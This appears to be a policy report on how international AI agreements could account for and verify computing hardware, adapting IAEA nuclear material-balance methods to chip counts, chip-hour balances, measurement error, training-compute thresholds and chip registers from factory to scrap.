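# Choosing the unit of account for AI compute: chips, racks, data halls, campuses and cloud regions

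## What an accounting unit is and how AI computing is laid out

An accounting unit is a bounded set of computing hardware for which an operator declares one inventory and a verifier draws up one balance. The operator is the company or state that runs the hardware, and the verifier is the body or rival state that checks the declaration. Any agreement that limits or monitors the computing behind artificial intelligence (AI) needs such a unit, because the verifier can't check a count without knowing which hardware it covers. If an operator declares that 100,000 AI chips are "here", for example, the verifier has to know whether "here" means a room, a building, a fenced site or everything a cloud company runs in one part of a country.

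"The chips at Abilene" could mean the chips at one, two or all three of the AI sites in and around Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, reports in *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* that eight buildings there hold chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses. As of November 2026, those buildings have 824 megawatts (MW) of power for computing hardware. Epoch AI also reports that Microsoft has partnered with Crusoe, which built the eight buildings, on an adjacent 900 MW site. A third site is under construction 20 km away. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists it under Abilene too, and says that Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

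In its totals, Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator, whether or not a network connects them. Under this rule, the site 20 km away is separate, and the adjacent Microsoft site could arguably be counted either way. The rule works for estimating national capacity, but a verifier who has to determine whether 5,000 chips are missing needs a stricter one.

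### The material balance area

The same problem arose in nuclear safeguards more than fifty years ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists usually cite as INFCIRC/153, is the IAEA's model text for agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its unit is the material balance area, which paragraph 110 defines as an area where it is possible to determine the quantity of nuclear material in every transfer in or out and, when necessary, the physical inventory inside, by specified procedures.

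The definition does not depend on size, ownership or walls. A storeroom with a scale beside its only door qualifies, but an unmetered pipe through the back wall would disqualify even a much larger building.

Under paragraph 63, the state files two kinds of report for each area: an inventory change report, due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred, and a material balance report, due within 30 days of a physical count. Paragraph 67 lists the entries in the balance report. The report starts with the previous physical inventory, adds increases and subtracts decreases to reach a book figure, and adjusts that figure for any difference between the shipping area's and the receiving area's records. The last entries are the new physical count and the material unaccounted for (MUF), which is the difference between the adjusted book figure and the count. Each change report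 also identifies, where appropriate, the area the material left and the area that received it, so one area's decrease should appear as another's increase.

Under paragraph 30, the IAEA also reports its conclusion by area, stating the MUF over a given period and the limits of accuracy of that amount. A diversion therefore appears, if at all, as a quantity missing from a particular area's account. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares the practice to financial accounting and inventory control but warns that the differences are vast. One difference is that the amount of plutonium in a process line, unlike a bank balance, has measurement error.

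The operator sets up areas for its own books. The IAEA examines the facility's design and then decides which areas to use for its own accounts. Paragraph 46(b) gives four criteria for that decision.

- The size of an area should match the accuracy of the measurements. A 1% error on 100 kg is 1 kg, and on 1,000 kg it is 10 kg, so past some size the error swallows the amount that inspectors want to detect.
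- The boundary should take advantage of containment and surveillance, meaning walls, seals and cameras. If these give good assurance that nothing leaves by another route, inspectors can concentrate their measuring on a few key points.
- The IAEA may combine several areas, even areas at distinct sites, into one for its own accounts if that still meets its verification needs.
- If the state asks, the IAEA may agree to a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information, an arrangement that an AI developer might want for a hall that trains an unreleased model.

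Because areas may be combined, the operator and the verifier don't have to agree on a single level of detail. The operator can keep detailed records while the verifier calculates its balance over a larger combined area.

### From chip to region

The accounting applies to chips because tracking them intrudes less on other activities than tracking electricity, data or researchers would. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that high-end AI chips are fairly specialized and, once installed, physically bulky. Electricity has many other uses, and a training dataset or an algorithm takes up almost no space.

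AI computing is organized in nested layers. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* lists the layers of Microsoft's newest sites as silicon, server, rack, pod, building, campus and wide-area network. Cloud customers also see availability zones and regions, and building permits also show data halls.

The smallest unit is the chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). The Vera Rubin NVL72, the current flagship rack from the chip designer NVIDIA, holds 72 GPUs in eighteen trays of four. Some buyers still prefer conventional servers, and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* includes one with eight GPUs, with up to nine of these servers in a rack. But the rack is starting to replace the server as the natural unit. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a server maker's guide, says the previous generation of chips proved that the rack should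 be the basic building block. NVIDIA's bandwidth specifications support this view. The fast links inside the rack carry 216 terabytes per second, nearly seven times the 32.4 terabytes per second of its ordinary network connections. Engineers call chips joined by such links a scale-up domain because the chips work almost as one machine.

A pod is a self-contained group of racks. NVIDIA's reference pod has 40 racks and 1,152 GPUs. The GPUs are packed 72 to a rack, so they fill only 16 racks. The others hold general-purpose processors, storage, network switches and a different kind of AI chip that only runs finished models. The accounting rule determines whether those chips count. Epoch AI's *Methodology* addresses a similar question for its own estimates by limiting "compute" to AI-specialized chips and excluding the other computing on a campus.

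A data hall is a room of racks with shared power and cooling. From this level up, a unit's name is no guide to its size. Converge Digest, a trade publication, describes a Schneider Electric reference design with up to 1,152 GPUs in a hall. At Abilene, one building has four halls, according to a regulatory filing cited by Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's figure for a building is about 50,000 chips. If those chips are split evenly, each hall has about 12,500. A treaty clause that applied to "each data hall" would therefore cover units whose chip counts differ by a factor of about eleven.

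The builder's announcement for that site shows how easily racks and chips can be confused. Crusoe (2025) said each building could operate up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s" on a single network. An NVL72 is a rack of 72 chips, so this literally means 3.6 million chips per building. At roughly 140 kilowatts (kW) each, the racks in one building would draw about 7,000 MW, but Crusoe gave the total capacity of the campus as 1,200 MW. Crusoe surely meant 50,000 chips. The mistake is harmless in a press release, but it would make the chip count in a declaration wrong by a factor of 72.

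The campus consists of eight such buildings and would hold perhaps 400,000 chips if the later buildings match the first. The term "data center" is ambiguous at this level. Epoch AI uses it for both single buildings and whole campuses, while Baker and colleagues use it for a facility that hosts one or more clusters, and "cluster" for the computing equipment itself.

Above the campus, the layers no longer nest neatly. A cloud region is a provider's named group of data centers in one geographical area, and an availability zone is a part of a region designed to fail independently. Providers use both to tell customers where their work runs and what might fail together, so neither implies a quantity of chips. Physical networks can also connect sites in ways that don't match these groupings. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated long-distance network that joins its Fairwater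 site near Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, and a speaker in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites supporting one training job.

| Level | AI chips | Power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 2 to 3 kW | Even share of a rack's power |
| Tray or server | 4 to 8 | 8 to 25 kW | Even share of a rack's power |
| Rack | 72 | 140 kW (2025 models) to 227 kW (2026) | Microsoft; Supermicro |
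| Pod | 1,152 | 5 MW | NVIDIA; Supermicro |
| Data hall | 1,152 to about 12,500 | 2.3 to 26 MW | Converge Digest; Epoch AI, divided by four |
| Building | about 50,000 | 103 MW | Epoch AI |
| Campus | about 400,000 | 824 MW | Epoch AI, eight buildings |
| Availability zone | no typical figure | no typical figure | Defined by independent failure |
| Cloud region | no typical figure | no typical figure | Defined by geography |

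Companies also differ in what they count as power. The 824 MW figure for Abilene covers only computing hardware, while Crusoe's 1,200 MW covers the whole facility. The number of chips per megawatt varies too. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into 100 MW, or 400 per megawatt, while Supermicro allows 5 MW for 1,152 of the same chips, or 230 per megawatt. Part of the gap may come from provisioning, since NVIDIA says that supplying racks with less than their peak demand can fit up to 30% more GPUs into the same power budget.

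### What crosses the boundary

Computing work enters a cluster through a cable, whereas nuclear material enters an area through a door or a pipe. Network engineers sort the traffic by direction. North-south traffic crosses the cluster's outer boundary and includes users' questions and training data coming in, and answers and finished models going out. East-west traffic moves between machines inside the cluster, and in training it consists largely of the partial results that chips must constantly exchange.

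Traffic between two pods is east-west if the unit is the building, but it crosses the boundary if the unit is the pod. The choice of unit greatly changes how much traffic crosses the boundary. Microsoft's Fairwater design gives each GPU an 800-gigabit-per-second connection to the others, so more than 900 terabits per second could cross the boundary of a 1,152-GPU pod in such a cluster. If the unit is the whole cluster, that traffic stays inside, leaving only north-south traffic and any links to other sites to watch.

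A network tap is a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing along a cable. Baker and colleagues propose that both parties vet these taps and use them to compare the data moving between chips with the declared work. Suitable taps and methods for analyzing their output still need development.

An agreement could also create a boundary where the hardware has none. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to the outside. The slow links would be fast enough to send a model's text answers but far too slow for efficient training across groups. Such a group would resemble a material balance area, since the limit on link speed would serve as its boundary.

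### What the unit can and cannot catch

Baker and colleagues split verification into three jobs. The first is to check the declared uses of declared hardware, by confirming that the operator ran the training it reported and that the training complied with the rules. The second is to find undeclared uses of declared hardware, by checking whether the reported work accounts for all the computing the chips could have done. The third is to find undeclared hardware, either hidden within a known data center or located elsewhere.

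The accounting unit mainly serves the first two jobs. It fixes which chips a usage report covers and gives the total against which the reported work is checked. Scher and Thiergart describe an operator who would present a register of what its chips did, give evidence that the register is right, and argue that the chip-hours left over are too few for a violation. (A chip-hour is one AI chip available or in use for one hour.) Without a fixed set of chips, no one could calculate how many chip-hours are left over.

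The choice of unit helps less with hidden hardware. If the unit is a whole building, inspectors must check everything inside it, including undeclared racks, but this doesn't help them find an undeclared building. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret sites, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because advances in distributed training will let many data centers work as one. The accounts can still help, because a chip that leaves one declared unit and never arrives at another gives inspectors a lead.

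Baker and colleagues point out that a regime's chance of catching a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. Accounting for every chip in every rack therefore does little to help if the parties would miss an entire undeclared campus. They also note that small violations of different kinds can add up to a large one, and suggest setting each threshold low enough to leave a buffer. Small shortfalls add up across units in the same way. If a hundred units are each 50 chips short, 5,000 chips are missing, although no single account looks alarming.

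### Four tests for a candidate unit

The two conditions in paragraph 110 apply directly to AI computing. Someone must be able to count what is inside the unit and see what goes in and out. With chips and networks, it also matters whether the unit's boundary stays fixed. Because AI work is commercially valuable, a fourth consideration is what the declaration reveals.

Counting gets harder as the unit gets larger, as it does for plutonium, because the same percentage error covers more chips. A 1% miscount is less than one chip in a rack but 4,000 chips on a campus of 400,000. Baker and colleagues already call AI development "large-scale" when it uses thousands of chips for several months. Estimates from outside can't replace a count. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI's power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the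 time. That is good accuracy for estimates based on satellite images and permits, but it is too imprecise to detect a few thousand missing chips.

The nuclear model fits worst on transfers, which in AI computing can involve either hardware or work. Hardware moves slowly, by truck, and leaves a gap in a rack, while work can move over a cable in moments without any chip being moved. A building with guarded loading docks may score very well on hardware transfers but badly on work transfers if half of its training job is running in another state. Each candidate unit therefore needs separate marks for hardware and work on this test.

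A boundary is stable if product launches and software updates don't change it. A site can grow within a stable boundary. Abilene went from two operating buildings at the end of 2025 to an estimated eight by November 2026, and an account can record each addition as an increase. A boundary drawn around the scale-up domain would be harder to keep stable, because the domain is 72 chips in today's NVL72 rack, but NVIDIA plans a version that joins eight racks into one domain of 576, and a later design with 1,152. For similar changes in nuclear plants, INFCIRC/153 requires the state to submit design changes early enough for the IAEA to adjust its procedures, and to report without delay if containment has unexpectedly changed so that unauthorized removal has become possible.

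Operators will fight hardest over the disclosure test. INFCIRC/153 limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs for its task. For AI, Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, which would contain model weights and algorithms, the core property of an AI company. The level of the unit also affects how much is disclosed. A campus total reveals little, since anyone can already read an estimate of Abilene's buildings, power and chips on a public website. A monthly account of work for each rack could show a competitor how a developer divides its machines between training the next model and serving the current one.

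## Choosing what to count: chips, chip-hours or operations

After the parties draw a boundary, they have to decide whether to count chips, chip-hours or operations inside it. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Legal thresholds for large AI models are usually set in operations, which are the hardest of the three to measure from outside.

### Why the nuclear equation works

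The material balance report comes down to one equation:

MUF = beginning inventory + increases − decreases − ending inventory

Suppose a store starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg. It should hold 90 kg. If inspectors find 89.5 kg, the MUF is 0.5 kg, and they have to judge whether measurement error could explain it.

The equation works because the material persists. An inspector who arrives in December can weigh plutonium that came in January, regardless of what anyone did with it in between. Reactors use up some material, and the rules account for this. Under paragraph 11 of INFCIRC/153, safeguards on a quantity end only when the IAEA determines that it has been consumed, is too dilute for any relevant nuclear use, or is practically irrecoverable.

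Computing time can't be stored. If a chip sits unused for an hour, no one can use that hour later, and an inspector can't find it. A chip that has spent a month training a prohibited model also looks the same as one that spent the month answering customers' questions. There is therefore no ending inventory of computing to enter in the equation.

### Balancing chips and balancing hours

Chips do persist, so the nuclear equation carries over to them almost unchanged:

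missing chips = chips at the start + arrivals − departures − chips found

Inspectors can check a chip count with an item balance. If a building starts the month with 100,000 chips, receives 2,400 and sends back 900 faulty ones, it should hold 101,500. If inspectors find 101,460, then 40 are unaccounted for. Because chips are counted rather than weighed, an inaccurate scale can't explain the difference. Either the records or the count are wrong, or 40 chips have left the building. Scher and Thiergart rate inspections that check chip identifiers and counts as highly feasible within a year.

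An item balance can't reveal the misuse of a chip that never leaves its rack. All 101,500 chips could be in place after a month of undeclared training. To catch that, the verifier needs a time balance:

available chip-hours = declared work + verified idle and maintenance time + unexplained remainder

The left side comes from the item balance. Each chip adds 24 hours for every day it is inside the boundary, so a chip that arrives late in the month adds hours only for the remaining days.

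The remainder corresponds to MUF, but inspectors who doubt a chip-hour figure can only check records made at the time, whereas they can weigh plutonium again. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to make such records hard to rewrite. Network taps would capture evidence of what the chips did. The operator would keep this evidence and the verifier would receive a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The verifier could later demand random samples of the evidence and check them against the fingerprints.

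The line for declared work has to include everything the chips did, not only AI training. Baker and colleagues note that these chips also run non-AI workloads, and suggest that the operator could move such work to other processors or that the two sides could agree on a separate way to check it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides a voluntary precedent for this line. It includes a measure of how the company allocates its compute, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

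Idle time is easiest to verify when the chips are unplugged, because a chip without power can't be used to break any rule. For chips that stay plugged in, Baker and colleagues suggest electricity meters on the unit that powers each server, backed by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Chip-hours are also the industry's standard billing unit, so the verifier can compare reported chip-hours with invoices. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers add up the chip-hours used by each customer's jobs and check the total against the hours they billed. An invoice is weak evidence of work, though, since a customer may pay for reserved chips that sit idle.

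If the rule concerns only large training runs, the verifier can subtract some hours from the remainder without anyone estimating what the chips were doing. For example, it could subtract the hours of Scher and Thiergart's chip groups with slow outside links, even if the operator's records of those hours are incomplete.

### One month at a 100,000-chip cluster

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 chips for 30 days. That gives 100,000 × 24 × 30 = 72 million available chip-hours. The operator declares 60 million chip-hours of work, and the verifier confirms 9 million chip-hours of idle time and maintenance. That leaves 3 million chip-hours unexplained, which is about 4% of the total, or the equivalent of about 4,200 chips running all month.

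To compare this with a legal threshold, the verifier has to convert hours into operations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives the usual formula:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Three million chip-hours are 1.08 × 10^10 chip-seconds. If each chip has a peak rate of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of it, the remainder amounts to about 4.3 × 10^24 operations. At the same 40%, the whole cluster could perform about 10^26 operations in the month, or 10^25 in just under three days.

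The 40% utilisation figure strongly affects the result. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well engineers have fitted one to the other. The 3 million missing hours amount to 1.1 × 10^23 operations at 1% utilisation and 9.7 × 10^24 at 90%, a 90-fold difference.

A chip's peak rate also depends on the number format, because chips work faster on less precise numbers. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, the commenter Vladimir Nesov puts the 8-bit rate of NVIDIA's Rubin chip at 4.4 times its 16-bit rate, compared with about two times on older chips. A rule that limits "operations" without naming a number format would therefore mean different things on different hardware, and even on the same chip.

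### Estimating how much of the time the declared work explains

The example takes the 60 million hours of declared work as given. In practice, the operator might declare that it trained a model of a certain size on a certain amount of data. The verifier can calculate how many operations that training takes, but still has to decide how much chip time those operations account for.

The calculation is complicated because chips often do the same work twice. Training requires intermediate results from earlier steps, and chips can recompute these to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations, but the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. An honest operator could have a gap like this, so a verifier can't treat it as proof of a violation. At 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, the extra 5 × 10^24 operations take about 3.5 million chip-hours,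 more than the entire remainder in the example.

Engineers use two measures of utilisation, both based on floating-point operations (FLOP), the kind of arithmetic most AI work uses. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations the workload requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chip performs, including repeats. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare total use with declared use, all using sensors outside the chip.

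**Assume efficient work.** The verifier counts active chip-hours and calculates how many of them the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU)

The verifier should estimate MFU on the high side. If it assumed a low MFU, an operator that achieved a higher one would finish early and have chip-hours left over.

However, a high MFU estimate causes trouble for honest operators. In the example, 60 million hours at 40% MFU correspond to 8.64 × 10^25 declared operations. In the table, that declaration and the 9 million idle hours stay fixed, and only the verifier's assumed MFU changes.

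| Assumed MFU | Chip-hours explained by declared work | Unexplained remainder | Remainder in operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 63.2 million | −0.2 million | none |
| 40% | 60.0 million | 3.0 million | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| 45% | 53.3 million | 9.7 million | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 48.0 million | 15.0 million | 2.7 × 10^25 |

Lowering the assumed efficiency from 40% to 38% eliminates the remainder, and raising it from 40% to 50% makes the remainder five times as large. Neither change reflects anything the operator did. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best efficiency that operators can achieve in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and helping honest operators reach it, possibly with compensation. They note that training runs commonly achieve around 50%.

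**Estimate operations from measurements.** Here the verifier estimates how many operations the hardware performed, for example from its power use, and then calculates how many the declared work explains:

hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)

The ratio allows for recomputation, so this time the verifier should estimate it on the low side. The strictest value is 1, which allows for no recomputation. If the operator in the example had recomputed as much as in Scher and Thiergart's case, a ratio of 1 would leave 4.3 × 10^25 operations unexplained, ten times the original remainder. Baker and colleagues suggest that the rules could forbid operators from exceeding an agreed ratio, but forbidding all recomputation would make training considerably less efficient. The method suits inference (running a finished model) better, because HFU and MFU are normally equal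 during inference.

The measurement is also difficult. A chip uses power to do arithmetic, to move data and to stay on, and the shares change with the workload. Power also rises faster than clock speed. The weather has an effect too, and throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone constrain total operations only weakly. In the worst case, they leave room for more hidden work than a machine's whole declared capacity, although the strongest additional checks reduced that to about 6%. Readings at a site's boundary are coarser still, since they include cooling and other equipment.

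**Match physical signatures.** The verifier again counts active chip-hours, but accepts an hour as explained if the chip's measured behavior, such as its pattern of power use or data traffic over time, fits a workload the verifier has already checked. The verifier doesn't need to know utilisation, which is a large advantage.

Recent evidence is encouraging but comes from a small test. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU during idle time, training and inference. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If every chip in a 100,000-chip cluster had its own monitor with that false alarm rate, the verifier would get more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate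 the rate reliably, but a working system needs either a much lower rate or a way to combine signals from many chips.

The method also depends on complete and honest reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of declared idle time. The verifier would need to supervise the recordings and repeat them when the operator changes its software or hardware.

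Signature matching complements the efficiency method because, as Baker and colleagues note, an operator who finds a way to exceed the assumed efficiency may produce an unfamiliar signature. The efficiency method is harder to combine with measured operations in training. It cautiously assumes that the operator uses the chips as efficiently as possible. Efficient training usually involves some recomputation, but the strictest version of the measured-operations method assumes none. Chip-hours therefore look like the better basis for the account, with operations calculated at the end to compare with a threshold.

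### Which operations belong in the count

A balance of compute must include every operation, even those a legal threshold can leave out. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count all the computing they use on a model. They criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for guidance that leaves out recomputation and abandoned versions of a model. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported a direct development cost of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of training its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1.

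This dispute matters less for a time balance than for a threshold. Training the teacher occupied chips, so the hours would have to appear in the account of whichever unit contained those chips. The operator could argue about which model to assign the hours to, but omitting them would increase the remainder.

The same reasoning applies to work that a law exempts. Casper and colleagues would let developers exclude activities that only reduce risks to society, such as filtering illegal images out of training data, if they justify the exclusion in an itemized report. This is sensible for a threshold, because a developer might otherwise cut safety work to lower its operation count. But a time balance still needs a separate line for the exempt work.

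### How errors combine

The remainder is a small difference between large numbers, so small errors in those numbers can overwhelm it. Suppose, for illustration, that the typical error (one standard deviation) is 0.5% for the 72 million available hours, 2% for the 60 million declared hours and 5% for the 9 million idle hours. In chip-hours, these errors are 0.36 million, 1.2 million and 0.45 million.

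If the errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.3 million chip-hours, so the remainder is 3.0 million plus or minus 1.3 million. With two standard deviations allowed in each direction, a verifier could only say that the remainder was probably between 0.3 and 5.7 million. If all three errors shifted the remainder in the same direction, they would add up to 2.0 million.

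Most of the combined error comes from the declared work. A perfect chip count and a perfect record of idle time would reduce that error only from 1.33 million to 1.2 million. Money for better measurement should therefore go first to checking how long the declared work ought to take.

Collecting more months of data helps with some errors but not others. Independent errors partly cancel, so over twelve such months their combined error would be about 4.6 million chip-hours, not 16 million. A wrong assumption about MFU doesn't cancel, because it shifts the remainder in the same direction every month until someone corrects it. Paragraph 32 of INFCIRC/153 requires a state's accounting system to provide for evaluating the precision and accuracy of its measurements, and an AI agreement would need at least the same requirement.

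### How large a remainder should matter

Paragraph 28 of INFCIRC/153 defines the objective of nuclear safeguards as the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, so inspectors don't try to find every missing gram. A bomb needs kilograms of plutonium for physical reasons, and progress in other fields doesn't reduce that amount to grams. An AI agreement needs an equivalent figure, but the computing needed to train a model with a given level of ability keeps falling.

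*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The example cluster, with a quarter as many chips as the Abilene campus would hold, could perform 10^26 operations in a month.

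Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers since June 2026.

At 40% utilisation, reaching the 10^26-operation threshold takes about 69 million chip-hours, and reaching the 10^25 threshold takes about 6.9 million. If the example's remainder of 3 million chip-hours recurred every month, it would reach the lower threshold in less than three months and the higher one in almost two years.

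Over a year, a limit of 6.9 million chip-hours is only 0.8% of what the cluster has available. With the error of 4.6 million calculated above, an honest operator would exceed the limit by chance in about one year in fifteen, and a violator that diverted exactly 6.9 million chip-hours would stay under it about half the time. Those odds optimistically assume that errors in different months are independent. A time balance of this quality could support a 10^26 threshold, but for 10^25 the verifier would need better measurements or other evidence.

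Annual totals also don't help detect a run in time. The whole cluster could complete a run of 10^25 operations between two weekly reports, so the agreement would need alarms that work within hours, such as signature monitors, as well as a periodic balance.

In a *Shortform* thread, backslashN calls Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that monitors cover every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing than the plan assumes, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

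Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. "Most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones. Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's top models, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and guesses that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. Training an equally capable model would then still take 10^26 operations. That is a fair objection to abandoning compute limits, but the same efficiency gains mean a fixed limit wouldn't last. If the threefold guess is right, a significant quantity of 6.9 million chip-hours would have to fall to 2.3 million after one round of improvements.

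Small remainders may benefit less from new methods than large training runs do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements have little effect at small scale and grow more valuable as training compute increases. In Davidson's invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. A verifier therefore shouldn't apply a frontier lab's latest efficiency gain to every shortfall of a few thousand chip-hours. This is less reassuring for the remainder in this report's example, which is already close to 10^25 operations.

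The threshold also has to cover computing outside pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Radar Digital reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models predicted text almost equally well after pretraining, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for successful answers, can produce such gains. A limit on pretraining alone would not cover the computing used for this later stage, while a time balance counts the hours used in every stage.

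Research experiments raise a different problem, because no single experiment needs to be large. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra computing that Anthropic would have given its researchers, and that this favors limits on research compute. The public can't easily settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

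Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. Under this model, an operator that secretly used 10% more research compute, with the same labor, would make progress only about 4% faster. A remainder of a few percent might therefore be tolerable under a cap on research compute, even though the same number of chip-hours could be enough for a prohibited training run. An agreement that limits both research compute and training runs should set a separate significant quantity for each.

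Casper and colleagues recommend revising thresholds regularly, for example every three or six months. The significant quantity would have to change with the thresholds, and the accuracy the verifier demands might change too.

Cankaya doubts that totals are enough at any threshold. Many possible rules concern which models run and what people use them for, and a total of training operations gives little information about either. Cankaya would instead collect evidence that identifies every workload. Resource accounting would be one of several supporting checks, used to put an upper limit on how much work that evidence could have missed. Cankaya leaves open how much hidden work would matter, and whether the answer differs for training runs, reinforcement learning and inference.

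## Counting individual chips

The item balance and the time balance both start from a count of chips, so the most direct choice is to make each chip its own accounting unit. The account for a single chip then records only whether the chip is where the operator declared it to be.

Chips are a good unit of account partly because they are discrete and durable, so the nuclear accounting equation applies to them easily. A handful of companies design advanced AI chips, and one, Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures most of them, so a register can begin at a few production lines rather than with thousands of customers.

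The maker can also give every chip a serial number. Nuclear accountants can identify individual units in only part of their stock. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision approving a Commission Regulation* (2023), a draft of new safeguards rules for the European nuclear community, Euratom, defines an "item" as an identifiable unit such as a fuel assembly. It also covers material in bulk, such as powder, which has no individually identifiable units.

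Serial numbers make a chip register more flexible than any list of larger units. If a verifier knows where each chip is, they can total the chips by rack, building, company or country, and redo the totals if the parties redraw the boundaries. They can't work back to individual chips from building totals alone.

The agreement has to define "chip". NVIDIA's Blackwell and Rubin packages each contain two large pieces of silicon, so counting the pieces would give twice the total of counting the packages. The sensible choice is to count the part that carries the serial number and comes out of the server in one piece.

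Without a register of individual chips, the number smuggled past export controls can only be estimated. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, estimated that buyers linked to China could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. That figure is very uncertain because researchers have to extrapolate from known cases. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, said that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

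### A register from factory to scrap

A full register would track each chip throughout its life. At every handover, the party giving up the chip and the party receiving it should each file a record, so that if one record is missing, the other reveals the gap.

| Stage | Entry in the register | Records that can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | New serial number | Production and test logs |
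| Server assembly | Chip number tied to a server number | Server maker's parts list |
| Sale | New owner and destination | Invoice, export license, customs declaration, buyer's receipt |
| Installation | Site, rack and slot | Delivery note, rack plan, first connection to the network |
| Repair | Failed chip out, replacement in | Fault log, return ticket, spare-parts stock |
| Resale | New owner and site | Matching records from seller and buyer |
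| Scrapping | Entry closed | Destruction certificate that lists serial numbers |

The factory records are the most useful, because they set the total that all later entries have to add up to. If a maker's logs list a million chips and operators declare 950,000, the verifier knows that the other 50,000 are in transit, in storage, scrapped or missing.

Sales are harder to follow. Tavenner explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that each transaction is an opportunity for diversion. An inspector may learn little about where the chip is now, even from an accurate record of the first sale. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the server's maker said it had shipped the machine to Malaysia. In a register with paired entries, the Malaysian recipient would have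 to produce either the server or the next owner's receipt.

Investigators can reconstruct some of this trail afterwards. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace restricted NVIDIA chips to likely users in China. This work produces valuable leads about particular buyers, but it can't produce a balance because nobody obliged the buyers to account for what they received.

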